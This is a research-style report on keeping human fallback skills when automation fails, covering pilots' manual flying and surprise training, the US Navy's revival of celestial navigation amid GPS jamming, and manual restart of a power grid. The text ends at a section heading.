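IATA, the airlines' trade association, surveyed pilots around the world about their employers' rules on manual flying for its *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills Report* (2020), which drew 5,650 responses. Of those who answered the question, 36% said their airline allowed manual flying without limits. The figure was 57% in Europe and 13% in the Middle East and North Africa. About three in ten said their airline's policy was to engage the autopilot as soon as possible after take-off and disengage it as late as possible before landing. On a long-haul flight, that policy leaves pilots a few minutes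 of practice. Others reported policies that favoured manual flying, including one of flying a raw-data approach at least once a month.

Even where the manual permits hand-flying, pilots may avoid it. Airlines routinely analyse recorded flight data, and some pilots told IATA that managers used the data to punish deviations. One wrote that "no one takes risks flying manually". Pilots get even less practice at high altitude, because the rules for closely spaced cruising traffic require the autopilot and airlines seldom cover cruise in the simulator. IATA's respondents volunteered, and few came from some regions, so the survey is more useful for showing how widely policies differ than for estimating how much pilots hand-fly worldwide.

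Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a smaller, more recent survey of training managers and chief pilots at 23 airlines. Of those surveyed, 30% admitted they knew little about how well their pilots could fly manually. Respondents also said less experienced pilots practised less than experienced ones. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the results, described separate flight data from one airline in which 25% to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on approach, though their landings did not necessarily show up as bad.

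### What regulators ask for

Regulators have long limited how long a pilot can go without flying. Casner and colleagues see the influence of the early forgetting research in the US rules. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by looking outside, but loses the right to fly under instrument rules, which demand more thinking, after only six months. These limits do little about automation, because busy airline pilots easily avoid long breaks.

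Regulators have relied on advice when dealing with automation. According to Leonidov, a 2013 bulletin from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, recommended manual flying in every pilot's refresher training and, where practical, on ordinary flights. In 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to let pilots disconnect the autopilot as often as was safe, and in November 2022 it issued a circular on managing the flight path. According to Halldale, the FAA wants airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand and to avoid overly prescriptive automation policies. A regional paper from ICAO, the UN aviation body, notes that the FAA also counts thinking and communication among the skills of manual flight. This definition fits Casner's results better than one based on handling alone.

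The current European version is EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which replaced the 2013 bulletin in June 2025. Its recommendations are still not mandatory. A summary of the same title by the flight school Swan Fly (2025) says airlines should build manual practice into training and suitable flights after weighing workload, weather and the complexity of the airspace. Pilots must pass regular proficiency checks, but these usually include only short stretches of manual flying, and Leonidov found no specific requirement for manual practice between annual checks.

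Casner and colleagues offered two remedies for the loss of thinking skills. Pilots could practise navigation and diagnosis more often, possibly on ordinary computers, or they could follow the automation more actively while it flies. They doubted whether people can actively follow a system for long when it seldom fails. They also warned that their reassuring result on control skills assumes thorough early training. If airlines cut that training, future pilots may have less skill to retain. Bainbridge raised the same worry about later generations of plant operators.

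None of these experiments links hand-flying practice to accident rates. Leonidov counted 73 cases of loss of control in flight between 2010 and 2024 and reports that poor manual flying, late recognition or wrong control inputs contributed to 41 of them. He concedes that the effect of fading skill is hard to isolate. Practice on passenger flights carries some risk, which Ebbatson says regulators need to weigh against the benefit. Simulators remove that risk, but Advani considers them too forgiving to replace practice in real weather and traffic.

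## Experiments on scripted and surprise training

Airline pilots usually arrive at a simulator check knowing which failures they will face. Regulators require standard scenarios for these checks, and airlines often run training sessions just as predictably. These scripted exercises give pilots plenty of practice at carrying out a response but little at working out which response they need.

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, 2015) summarises a 2013 study by Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, who tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had been in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways they had not met before. Geven concluded that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its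 many forms, and that routine drills leave this step out.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost reliable speed readings over the Atlantic. It stalled at high altitude, the pilots took the wrong steps to recover, and all 228 people aboard died. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found the two junior pilots at the controls were "completely surprised", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Air France crash in Atlantic blames pilots, training* (2012).

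The BEA also criticised airlines' training exercises as "repetitive, well known to crews" and said they did not test the capacity to react to the unexpected (quoted in Daily Quiddity, *The Air France 447 crash investigation*, 2013). It wanted instructors to surprise trainees (The Christian Science Monitor, *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*). EASA responded that it was already taking action on pilot training. EU rules now require airlines to cover startle and surprise in several parts of their training, including teamwork and recovery from loss of control (Masson, *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, EASA website, 2026).

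### Startle and surprise

Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening. Surprise is the recognition that events don't match what one expected. Either can occur without the other, as when a slowly developing fault surprises a pilot or an expected loud noise startles one.

Researchers expect startle and surprise to impair pilots in different ways. Startle causes stress, which interferes with thinking and control of the aircraft. A surprised pilot has to find a new explanation for what is happening, which psychologists call reframing, before choosing an action. Stress makes reframing harder, so a pilot who is both startled and surprised may be unable to find a new explanation.

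The direct effects of startle pass quickly. In *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals*, Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues (2025) cite laboratory studies in which people took up to 10 seconds to recover normal performance at tracking a target and up to 31 seconds at a visual matching task. Sharma's team also trained software to distinguish startle from surprise using signals such as heartbeat and skin conductance. The software was right 85.7% of the time, but the team had only 17 recordings of each reaction, from people who had never flown.

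Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, compared the effects of startle and surprise on 26 professional pilots. Each flew eight simulated scenarios, including a lightning strike meant mainly to startle and a blank display meant mainly to surprise. While flying, they listened to a series of numbers and clicked a button once for odd and twice for even. Their reactions were 49 milliseconds slower for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise had no significant effect after the researchers accounted for startle and for differences between pilots and scenarios.

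Masson, by contrast, considers surprise the more important of the two in real operations. The disagreement may come from Chen's team measuring how well people told odd numbers from even ones, which someone can do even after completely misunderstanding a failure. Chen and colleagues also suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much reframing.

### The same stall, announced and unannounced

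Casner's team did not report checking how surprised its pilots were, so the unfamiliar circumstances might simply have made the task harder. Landman, Groen and colleagues addressed this in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017) by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once with a warning and once without.

The pilots first practised recovering from eight upsets, repeating the last until they got it right. Each pilot then faced an announced stall and an unannounced one, in an order that varied between pilots. The standard recovery from a stall is to disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, push the nose down, level the wings and add thrust as needed. The researchers told pilots that the announced stall would happen when they passed a landmark. Before the unannounced stall, they pretended that the experiment had moved on to illusions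 of motion and asked each pilot to rate any motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle. While the pilot was looking at the scale, a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

| Step in the recovery | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnected the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
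| Used the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

No pilot completed more of these steps in the unannounced stall than in the announced one. All 20 still recovered safely, losing only about 190 feet more altitude on average. They rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10, compared with 1.4 for the announced stall, but their anxiety was not significantly higher. The main problem therefore seems to have been the mismatch with what they expected rather than fear.

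The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of surprise, because pilots in the unannounced stall were also looking away from their instruments. Looking away probably explains part of the delay in their first response, which took 4.1 seconds instead of 2.0. It less easily explains why fewer of them began with the right control once they had looked up. Many pilots also missed steps in the announced stall, and Landman and colleagues concede that full mastery might protect against surprise. Casner's study casts some doubt on this, since his pilots handled the familiar versions faultlessly but struggled with the unfamiliar ones.

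### Predictable and varied practice

In 2018, the same Dutch team tested whether unpredictable and varied practice would help. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type most of them had flown only a little. Ten practised in this way and ten in a predictable way. The researchers assigned pilots at random, except for three whom they moved to balance the groups' experience.

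Every pilot flew 14 short runs in about 30 minutes. Six were take-offs in which an engine failed. The others were low passes over the runway, four with a rudder failure and four with an engine failure. When one engine fails, the other pushes the aircraft to one side and makes it roll. The pilot can correct this with the control surfaces, but these become less effective as the aircraft slows, and below about 80 knots they cannot counteract one engine at high power. Lowering the working engine's power reduces the imbalance.

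The predictable group learned in advance what would fail and how to respond, then practised the same failure several times in a row. The varied group learned only that something would fail. The researchers explained the fault after the first of every two runs and switched to a different kind of failure after the second. They also varied the timing of the failure, the side it affected, the wind and the visibility. Pilots in the varied group took longer to identify failures during practice.

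The main test combined these failures in a new way. During take-off from an unfamiliar airport, the right engine gradually lost 60% of its power. The left engine then faltered for three seconds, and the researchers told the pilots that both engines were unreliable but usable. Later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised dealing with uneven thrust, but not landing with it. If they slowed down as usual and then added power, they could lose control, so they needed to land faster than normal, or to use little power and descend more steeply.

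Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, and the other came down elsewhere. In the predictable group, two of the ten landed on the runway, four came down elsewhere and four lost control in the air. With so few pilots, the true difference in success rates could plausibly be anywhere between about 27 and 87 percentage points.

When their speed fell to 80 knots near the end of the flight, pilots in the varied group had the better engine at an average of 19% of full throttle, compared with 56% in the predictable group. Three pilots in the predictable group added power when the aircraft stopped responding to the controls, which made the problem worse.

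Just before the main test, the researchers checked whether varied practice had got pilots used to surprises in general, which could explain the varied group's results. They gave both groups a fault that neither had practised, an airspeed indicator that read lower and lower. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the predictable group 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The groups' ratings of surprise, startle and understanding did not differ significantly either.

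Better handling of the aircraft doesn't explain the result either. Both groups made a crosswind landing without a working rudder before and after the training, and they improved by similar amounts. The varied group did better only in the test where it helped to know how thrust, speed and control affect one another, and its pilots rated those failures as easier to understand. These results suggest that varied practice gave them a better understanding of the aircraft.

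*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* raises another possibility, that varied training reduces the fear that makes startle worse. In the main test, the varied group reported somewhat less startle, but the difference was not significant. Both groups gave the same average startle rating for the airspeed fault, which suggests that reduced fear was not the main cause. However, that comparison included only nine pilots from each group, so it could have missed a modest general benefit.

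The experiment also can't separate the effects of hiding the failure, varying the conditions and mixing different failures. An organisation that keeps the content of its annual drill secret but uses the same event every year would copy only part of the method. Three pilots in the varied group lost control of the roll during practice, which may have taught them the danger directly, although the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded.

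Trainers also need to choose the faults carefully, because the benefit of surprise drills did not clearly extend beyond the kind of problem the pilots had practised. This supports Bainbridge's advice that simulator training should cover every category of failure.

### Teaching pilots to pause

Another approach is to teach one general routine for any unexpected event. EASA commissioned a study of this from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), which worked with the airline KLM. *Startle Effect Management* (2018) describes a routine called "Unload, Roll, Power", named after the steps for recovering an aircraft from an upset. Pilots first sit back, breathe deeply and check on their colleague. They then call out what they observe without interpreting it, and decide what to do only after that.

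NLR had complete observations of 19 pilots who flew one test before any instruction and another after a classroom and simulator session. The number who called out their observations before interpreting them, as the course had taught them to do, rose from 8 to 16. The two tests used different events, an electrical failure and a lightning strike, and there was no untrained group for comparison. The result is good evidence that pilots can learn the routine quickly, but weak evidence that it helps them deal with failures.

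After the session, 28 of 44 pilots said they would use the routine in future and another 11 said they probably would. About two months later, 18 pilots answered a follow-up questionnaire. Half had experienced a startling or surprising event since the training, but only one had used the routine to control emotions during the event. Seven had used the routine in other circumstances. Masson's conclusion that targeted training can "systematically" reduce the effects of startle and surprise is stronger than these results support.

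*The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 airline pilots who had learned a similar routine with 12 who had not. The routine's steps were to calm down, observe, outline the problem and lead (COOL). All 24 pilots practised on the same five scenarios and then faced four new ones. The researchers scored them against a list of appropriate actions.

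| Average share of criteria met | Learned the routine | Did not learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate control of the aircraft | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis of the fault | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The pilots who had learned the routine made better decisions, such as leaving more room for the landing, even though they were no better at identifying the fault. But they were worse at keeping the aircraft under control in the first moments. In one scenario, cargo slid towards the tail and forced the nose up violently. Recordings survived for eight of the trained pilots who had this problem. Five of them began calling out instrument readings before they had brought the nose back down, although the researchers had told them beforehand that flying the aircraft came first.

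In another scenario, the flaps on one wing failed to extend and the aircraft began to roll. Four of the trained pilots let it bank more than 40 degrees, while none of the untrained pilots did. Recordings survived for two of the four pilots, and neither had started calling out readings before recovering, so distraction by the routine may not explain every error.

In *Easy as ABC*, Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023) tested a shorter routine that puts control first: aviate, breathe, check. The study involved 25 airline pilots, 13 of whom learned the routine. In the cargo scenario, pilots rated it more useful than the earlier pilots had rated COOL, but the comparison is rough because the earlier study used a five-point scale and this one a ten-point scale. The new routine had no significant effect on stress, mental effort or the one decision used to measure performance.

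A study by Gillen had a more encouraging result with full crews. As the Flight Safety Foundation describes it, 40 two-pilot crews flew either a low-altitude or a high-altitude emergency, some after brief training. In the low-altitude emergency, the ten trained crews averaged 3.70, while the ten untrained crews averaged 2.60, below the US standard for airline pilots. The training improved how well the crews flew, but all of them, trained or not, eventually recovered.

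Evidence from real flights comes mainly from surveys. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed airline pilots about their experience with a startle management method. *First Look*, a summary for the training industry by Blundell, van Rooij and colleagues, reports that pilots use the method and find it helpful. It also describes a "startle paradox", in which the method is harder to carry out when pilots need it most, such as when a cockpit window cracks. Surveys can show that pilots like a routine, but not how they would have coped without it.

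### Retention and transfer to real work

The pilots in the 2018 experiment took the main test in the same session as their practice, so the result does not show whether the benefit lasts. It may last, because varied practice made pilots slower during training but better in the test afterwards. Nursing students who spaced out their CPR sessions similarly performed worse at the end of training but kept their skill for longer. Whether varied practice has the same lasting effect on fault diagnosis is still unknown. An organisation that drills once a year would need a study that retests people after 6 and 12 months.

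NLR considers it almost impossible to reproduce the startle and surprise of a real emergency in a simulator, because pilots expect trouble and know they cannot be hurt. In Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*, the systems engineer David Woods says that pilots respond faster in simulators, and that a response that takes 5 to 10 seconds there might take twice as long in a real event. The experiments may therefore understate how badly surprise affects people. They could also overstate how well a routine works, if real stress stops people from using it.

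Most of these experiments tested one pilot flying alone. In an airliner, a colleague might catch a mistake or share the same wrong idea of what has failed. The pilots in the 2018 experiment also had the controls, the instruments and permission to act, so the experiment tested only their skill, which is one part of fallback capacity. No-notice drills by whole organisations can test the other parts too.

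## A programme's record: the US Navy and celestial navigation

Celestial navigation means finding a ship's position from the height of the sun, moon, planets or stars above the horizon. The US Navy taught it for generations, stopped once satellites could replace it, and began to bring it back within a few years. The Navy's records cover what it taught and what it ordered crews to practise, but contain much less about how well sailors can navigate this way.

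### How the Navy dropped the skill and restored it

The US Naval Academy taught its trainee officers celestial navigation for more than a century until 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation*. By then GPS could locate a ship to within feet. A review panel judged the compulsory course outdated, and the Academy replaced it with lessons on computer navigation. The Navy ended all celestial training in the fleet in 2006 but resumed it for ships' navigators in 2011. The Academy brought back brief lessons in 2015.

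The Navy's own account, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), dates the Academy's removal of celestial navigation to 2006 instead of 1998. Some teaching probably continued after the full course ended, since HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars* describes the Academy as dropping the training "altogether" in 2006. The Academy later restored only three hours of instruction, within an existing third-year course. The Maritime Institute's *Celestial Navigation (Operational Level)*, a course for merchant officers that meets the international minimum, takes three weeks.

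Rear Admiral Michael White, then head of Navy training, explained why the Navy had stopped teaching celestial navigation in KPBS's *U.S. Navy Brings Back Navigation By The Stars For Officers*. Young officers had to learn the Voyage Management System, a complex electronic chart system, and training time was limited. The system later became easier to use, and White wanted officers to understand the fundamentals again.

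Officials disagreed about how much the fear of cyberattacks had influenced the Academy's decision. An officer in its navigation department told the Los Angeles Times that the trouble with relying on computers was that "there's no backup", and the newspaper gave cyberattacks as the reason for the change. A Navy spokeswoman told HeraldNet that they had played no part, although one of the Academy's instructors, Lieutenant Alex Reardon, gave them as a reason for the class. Arneson thought electrical faults and satellite malfunctions were more likely than cyberattacks to cause a failure. Reardon had been on a ship that lost all power when its generators flooded, and found it "a little bit scary" not to be comfortable with celestial navigation.

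An instructor at the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, helped the Navy rebuild its teaching by sharing course materials. The Navy also still employed people who had learned before the gap. *Written in the Stars* (Lowe, 2020) describes a senior chief who started practising in 1999 and later trained the navigation team of the aircraft carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower. If the Navy had waited thirty years, it would have had few such people left, which is the problem Bainbridge foresaw for automated plants.

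The U.S. Navy lengthened its course for ships' navigators from four weeks to five in February 2015 and opened it to senior enlisted sailors. The course now lasts seven weeks, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet*. The school for quartermasters, the Navy's enlisted navigation specialists, also resumed teaching celestial navigation in 2015 or 2017, depending on the account. Glunt (2026) reported in *Surface Warfare Engineering School Command (SWESC) Great Lakes Trains Navy Quartermasters* that instructors were teaching it to new quartermasters in April 2026.

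The U.S. Navy's *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Quartermaster (QM)* (2026) lists finding a position from the morning or evening stars as a core task for junior petty officers. They must also be able to spot signs of jammed or faked GPS signals. Petty officers two grades higher must be able to supervise a full day's navigation without GPS.

### How a star sight works

A navigator uses a sextant to measure a star's altitude, its angle above the horizon. At any moment, each star is directly above one point on the Earth, and it appears lower in the sky the further the observer is from that point. One altitude therefore places the ship somewhere on a large circle around the point. Measuring a second star in another direction gives a second circle, and the ship is where the two cross.

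These circles are usually too big to draw on a working chart. Navigators instead draw a short piece of each one, close to where they think they are, as a straight "line of position". *The American Practical Navigator*, the standard American manual, covers the method in a chapter called *Sight Reduction*, which divides it into six steps:

1. Correct the sextant reading for known errors, such as the bending of light by the atmosphere. The result is the observed altitude, Ho.
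2. Look up the body's position in an almanac for the exact time of the measurement.
3. Choose an assumed position near the ship's estimated one.
4. Calculate the altitude and direction the body would have from the assumed position.
5. Compare the calculated altitude with the observed one.
6. Draw the line of position.

The formula for the fourth step is:

sin Hc = sin L sin d + cos L cos d cos LHA

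*Hc* is the calculated altitude and *L* is the latitude of the assumed position. The declination, *d*, is the latitude of the point directly beneath the body. *LHA*, the local hour angle, is how many degrees west of the observer's meridian the body's meridian lies.

Suppose *L* is 35° N, *d* is 20° N and *LHA* is 30°. The first product is 0.5736 × 0.3420 = 0.1962, and the second is 0.8192 × 0.9397 × 0.8660 = 0.6666. Their sum is 0.8628, which is the sine of about 59°38′.

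If the navigator observed 59°44′, the body is 6 minutes of arc higher than it would look from the assumed position, so the ship must be closer than that position to the point beneath the body. One minute of arc on the Earth's surface is one nautical mile, so the navigator measures 6 nautical miles from the assumed position towards the body, in this example in direction 248°, roughly west-south-west. The line of position passes through that point at right angles to this direction. The line is really part of a circle with a radius of 1,816 nautical miles, so treating a short piece of it as straight adds little error. *Sight Reductions*, the chapter in a later edition, gives the error as no more than three-eighths of a mile for an altitude of 70°, if the assumed position is reasonably close.

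The method depends on an accurate clock. The Earth turns through one minute of arc every four seconds, so a clock that is four seconds wrong can shift the line by up to a nautical mile. The navigator also needs an almanac, and the Navy's standard reference remains the U.S. Naval Observatory's *The Nautical Almanac*, which lists the positions of the sun, moon and planets for every hour. Finally, the sky must be clear enough and the horizon visible. Stars and horizon are visible together only around dawn and dusk, so the navigator normally cannot take a sight at night.

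GPS is accurate to within yards. Academy instructors put a skilled navigator's error at 1.5 to several miles, and beginners do much worse. One sailor on the Eisenhower told Lowe that her first position was 40 nautical miles out, though she later got within 10. According to the Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *Celestial navigation*, US merchant officers must measure three stars during one twilight, each to within 2 minutes of arc, to qualify for ocean voyages. A 2-minute error moves a line of position by 2 nautical miles.

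Navy crews can do the arithmetic with a program called STELLA, whose calculations are accurate to about 30 metres, according to *Sight Reductions*. So nearly all the remaining error comes from the measurement, the part that takes practice at sea.

### Crossing an ocean without GPS

In February 2022 the assault ship USS Essex sailed about 1,800 nautical miles from Hawaii to California while its bridge team used no electrical navigation equipment, not even STELLA. The ship's navigator and an instructor from the Navy's navigator course organised the voyage and described it in *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation* (O'Donnell and Chlaupek, 2025). The ship drifted 5 nautical miles off its planned track on the first day and then stayed within 2. An earlier Navy account, *Stars Guide Essex Home* (DVIDS, 2022), gives 2 miles as the average distance off track.

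The team had to get used to going 12 hours overnight without a new position, and cloud twice stretched the gap to more than 15. In between, it relied on dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position and its speed, course and time travelled since then. At 16 knots, a one-degree course error puts a ship more than 3 nautical miles off after 12 hours.

The voyage also kept both organisers on or near the bridge for about 18 hours a day, and the hand calculations alone took three to four hours. A ship that lost GPS in wartime would need to free its navigator from most other duties. The voyage also needed the captain's approval, and the navigator told DVIDS that most captains would have thought the plan too risky.

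This was a scripted exercise under very good conditions. The crew had kept paper plots on two earlier ocean crossings and checked them against GPS, and an expert teacher was on board. Sailors in another part of the ship monitored its true position and would have stepped in if it had strayed 10 nautical miles from its track. The voyage shows that a well-prepared crew can cross an ocean this way, but it is weak evidence of how an average crew would cope if it lost GPS without warning.

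*Celestial Navigation on USS Patriot (MCM 7)* (Fairbanks, 2020) describes an 1,100-mile voyage off Japan in 2020 on which the minesweeper had a similar safeguard. Its crew used STELLA for the calculations and relied on dead reckoning when it was cloudy. The destroyer USS Porter crossed the Atlantic by the stars in June 2023, after its navigator and senior quartermaster expressed interest. All three ships thus had people who wanted to try, and the Navy is less likely to publicise a voyage that goes badly.

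### Orders to practise and actual practice

A midshipman told HeraldNet that the Academy's three hours of classes taught the theory very well but that learning to use a sextant in the field could take a year. The classes were never meant to produce navigators. The longer course for ships' navigators had a similar limit when Patriot's navigator took it. He told Fairbanks that students received ready-made sextant readings to enter into STELLA, whereas at sea "the problems are not set-up".

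Practice on board is supposed to fill this gap. Since 2015 a Navy manual has required every ship to carry out a full set of celestial observations and calculations each day. O'Donnell, the instructor from the Essex voyage, has asked more than 1,000 students on the navigator course whether they had ever completed a full set. Fewer than half had, and most admitted that celestial navigation was the first duty they dropped when administrative work increased. The count was informal, but it suggests that the rule alone did not make daily practice routine.

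The amount of practice varied widely between ships. In 2020 sailors on the Eisenhower practised every day, while Patriot's captain said that crews rarely practised at sea. The Coast Guard also neglected practice, according to a 2017 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute. Most of the service's sextants were handled more often for annual inventories than by watch officers, despite a policy that its largest ships stay proficient.

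By summer 2026 the commander of the Navy's surface forces had ordered all ships to practise celestial navigation on open-ocean crossings. O'Donnell and Chlaupek want navigators to hand in the previous day's worksheet with the ship's noon report, which would at least let the captain check whether anyone had done the work.

There is less evidence of skill. The U.S. Department of War credits the longer navigator course with a 17% rise in graduation and pass rates among enlisted sailors, and an instructor there describes bridge crews as "far more confident". Neither shows how accurately a crew can navigate at sea. The Navy does not seem to have published the errors of a representative sample of ships, or compared crews that practise daily with crews that don't. *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?* (Seck, 2026) describes a related project, due to last a year, that uses virtual reality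 to test how much people notice and remember with and without navigation aids.

### GPS jamming at sea

Interference with GPS has become far more common since the Navy brought the sextant back. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signal, while spoofing replaces it with a false one. Reports often call both "jamming". A spoofed ship may also mislead other ships, because it broadcasts its false position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) and that position appears on their displays.

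Lloyd's List reported that more than 100 cargo ships appeared to jump to Beirut airport in April 2024. In June 2025, interference around the Strait of Hormuz affected about 1,600 vessels, according to The Maritime Executive's *Constant GPS Jamming Disrupts Navigation in Strait of Hormuz* (2025). That October, Qatar brought the whole country's shipping to a safe stop, halting navigation for two days because of GPS disruption, according to Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat*.

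After the United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Windward counted nearly 1,100 ships in the Gulf affected by interference within 24 hours, and more than 1,650 on 7 March. Windward sells ship-tracking services and so has an interest in the problem, but others describe the same pattern. By 12 April, JMIC (2026), an information centre that advises merchant ships, considered the interference sporadic and localised and noted an improvement in the Gulf since mid-March. Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026) reports that in May, after fresh Iranian attacks, about 120 ships appeared inland near Abu Dhabi, apparently moving at nearly 50 knots.

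These cases strengthen the argument for having some backup to GPS more than they strengthen the argument for the sextant. The Strait of Hormuz is 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and a position that may be several miles out and many hours old is of little use there. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (2026) suggests that an experienced crew could get a single ship through by eye. Avoiding other ships whose displayed positions are false is harder, and celestial navigation cannot help with that. Even Patriot's crew went back to standard methods in the busy approaches to port.

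Celestial navigation is better suited to a wartime loss of GPS in mid-ocean, where no land is in sight and an error of 2 miles rarely matters. It can also expose false GPS positions, but only when the error is large. A competent sight would expose a GPS position that puts a ship at an airport, but could easily fail to reveal a shift of half a mile.

### Other backups

Ships have other ways to navigate without GPS, most of which need less human skill. Inertial navigation uses a ship's own motion sensors to track its movements from a known starting point, so an enemy cannot jam it. Lowe explains that celestial navigation on the Eisenhower was the backup for losing both GPS and inertial navigation. Close to land, crews can use radar or take bearings on landmarks. The Maritime Executive's *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals* proposes a further backup that would use radio signals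 from communication satellites and mobile-phone towers.

| Backup | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial navigation | Power and a known starting position | Errors build up until the crew gets a new position |
| Radar | Power and a recognisable coast within range | Cannot fix a position in mid-ocean |
| Other radio signals | Power, a suitable receiver and working transmitters | An enemy may jam or destroy the transmitters |
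| Sextant, tables and paper chart | Sky, horizon, clock, almanac and practised people | Errors of miles and long gaps between positions |

The Navy is automating some of this work too. In October 2026, Seapower's *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026) reported a test in which an uncrewed aircraft navigated and landed on ships without GPS or a pilot. *Sight Reductions* mentions that STELLA's calculations are precise enough for automated celestial systems.

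The strongest argument for the sextant is that it shares few dependencies with the other backups. A flooded generator room, like the one on Reardon's ship, can disable GPS receivers, radar and inertial sensors together once their batteries run out. A sextant, a wound clock and a printed almanac would survive such a common-cause failure. But a ship without power has more urgent problems than finding its exact position, and it can't steer a new course until the engineers restore propulsion.

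## Rules, audits and exercises: restoring the power grid without its control systems

The US Navy orders its ships to practise celestial navigation but has little evidence of how often or how well they do it. Binding rules require North American power companies to prepare for a rarer emergency, in which they would have to restart a dead grid. The companies keep training records for auditors, and regulators have twice examined a sample of their plans in depth. Thousands of their staff also join a continental exercise every two years. But most of the companies that regulators asked had never rehearsed restarting the grid without its control systems.

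### How a black start works

Most large power plants need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and fuel systems run on it. After a blackout the grid can't supply any, so operators begin with a plant that can start by itself, such as a hydroelectric station or a gas turbine with its own diesel engine, and use its power to start other plants.

1. *Start the first generator.* The plant's crew brings it up to speed but leaves it disconnected from the grid.
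2. *Energise a path to the next plant.* Operators isolate a chain of lines and substations, the "cranking path", and switch it on section by section. The second plant then draws the power it needs to start. Operators have to watch the voltage, which tends to rise on long lines that carry little load.
3. *Add load in blocks.* Generators need some load to run steadily, so operators connect customers a few at a time. Nuclear plants and the pumping stations that move natural gas are among the priorities.
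4. *Hold the frequency.* One generator adjusts its output automatically to keep the alternating current at 60 hertz, the North American standard.
5. *Join the islands.* Companies usually restart several separate areas, or islands. Before connecting two of them, staff match their voltage, frequency and timing, because a mismatch can damage equipment or cause another blackout.

Adding load is delicate because a newly started island is small. When a block of customers comes on, the generators slow down until their controls let in more steam, water or gas. The frequency at first falls at this rate:

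*f* × Δ*P* / (2 × *H* × *S*)

Here *f* is the normal frequency and Δ*P* is the added load in megawatts. *S* is the combined rating of the running generators in megavolt-amperes, a unit close to megawatts. *H* is how many seconds the generators could supply their full rated output from the energy stored in their rotation.

On an island with generators rated at 200 megavolt-amperes and an *H* of 4 seconds, connecting a 10-megawatt neighbourhood makes the frequency fall by 0.375 hertz per second. After two seconds it would be 0.75 hertz low if the controls did not respond. On an intact grid 2,500 times as large, the frequency would fall by only 0.00015 hertz per second. Operators also have to estimate how much each block will draw, because fridges, heaters and air conditioners that have been off for hours all start together and use more than usual.

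Under NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3*, which governs these plans, this phase ends when operators no longer have to choose the next load to restore based on the need to control frequency or voltage.

### Restarting without SCADA or EMS

For the 2017 study, staff from FERC and NERC asked eight grid companies how they would carry out a restart without SCADA or EMS. The companies described these changes:

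| Step | Without SCADA or EMS |
|---|---|
| Finding out what has failed | Crews drive to selected substations and report what they see |
| Starting the first generator | Almost no change: the plant's crew starts it locally |
| Energising a path | Crews switch equipment on site, following spoken instructions |
| Adding load | Control room, substation and power plant coordinate by voice |
| Holding the frequency | The generator's controls still do it, and plant staff report the readings |
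| Joining islands | Specialists do it on site, as they would anyway |

The generators can keep their own frequency steady, but operators can no longer see the network or switch equipment themselves, and have to rely on conversations for both.

Substation meters generally show amperes, while control centres work in megawatts, so operators use reference tables to convert the readings. A current of 400 amperes corresponds to about 96 megavolt-amperes on a 138-kilovolt line and about 239 on a 345-kilovolt line. An operator who reads the meter correctly but looks up the wrong one of these voltages gets a figure that is wrong by a factor of 2.5.

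Staff also have to work out the state of the grid from the calls. Besides the "pinners" who mark up printed diagrams, companies assign scribes to log events and engineers to test the next step on an offline model. Extra supervisors update the reliability coordinator, the organisation that oversees the grid across a wider area. One company has a "communicator" who helps organise the readings from substations. Most companies use a spreadsheet to track each island's spare generating capacity, which determines how much load they can add and whether the island could survive losing a generator.

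These methods work best early on. As islands grow and join, operators increasingly need the state estimator and the other analysis programs that depend on SCADA. One company planned an offline model that staff could update every several hours, but the study team concluded that setting up such tools by hand may become less feasible at this stage. Companies said they might keep islands separate for longer so a new failure would black out a smaller area. They would be especially careful after a cyberattack if they weren't sure they had fixed the underlying problem.

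### Staffing a manual restart

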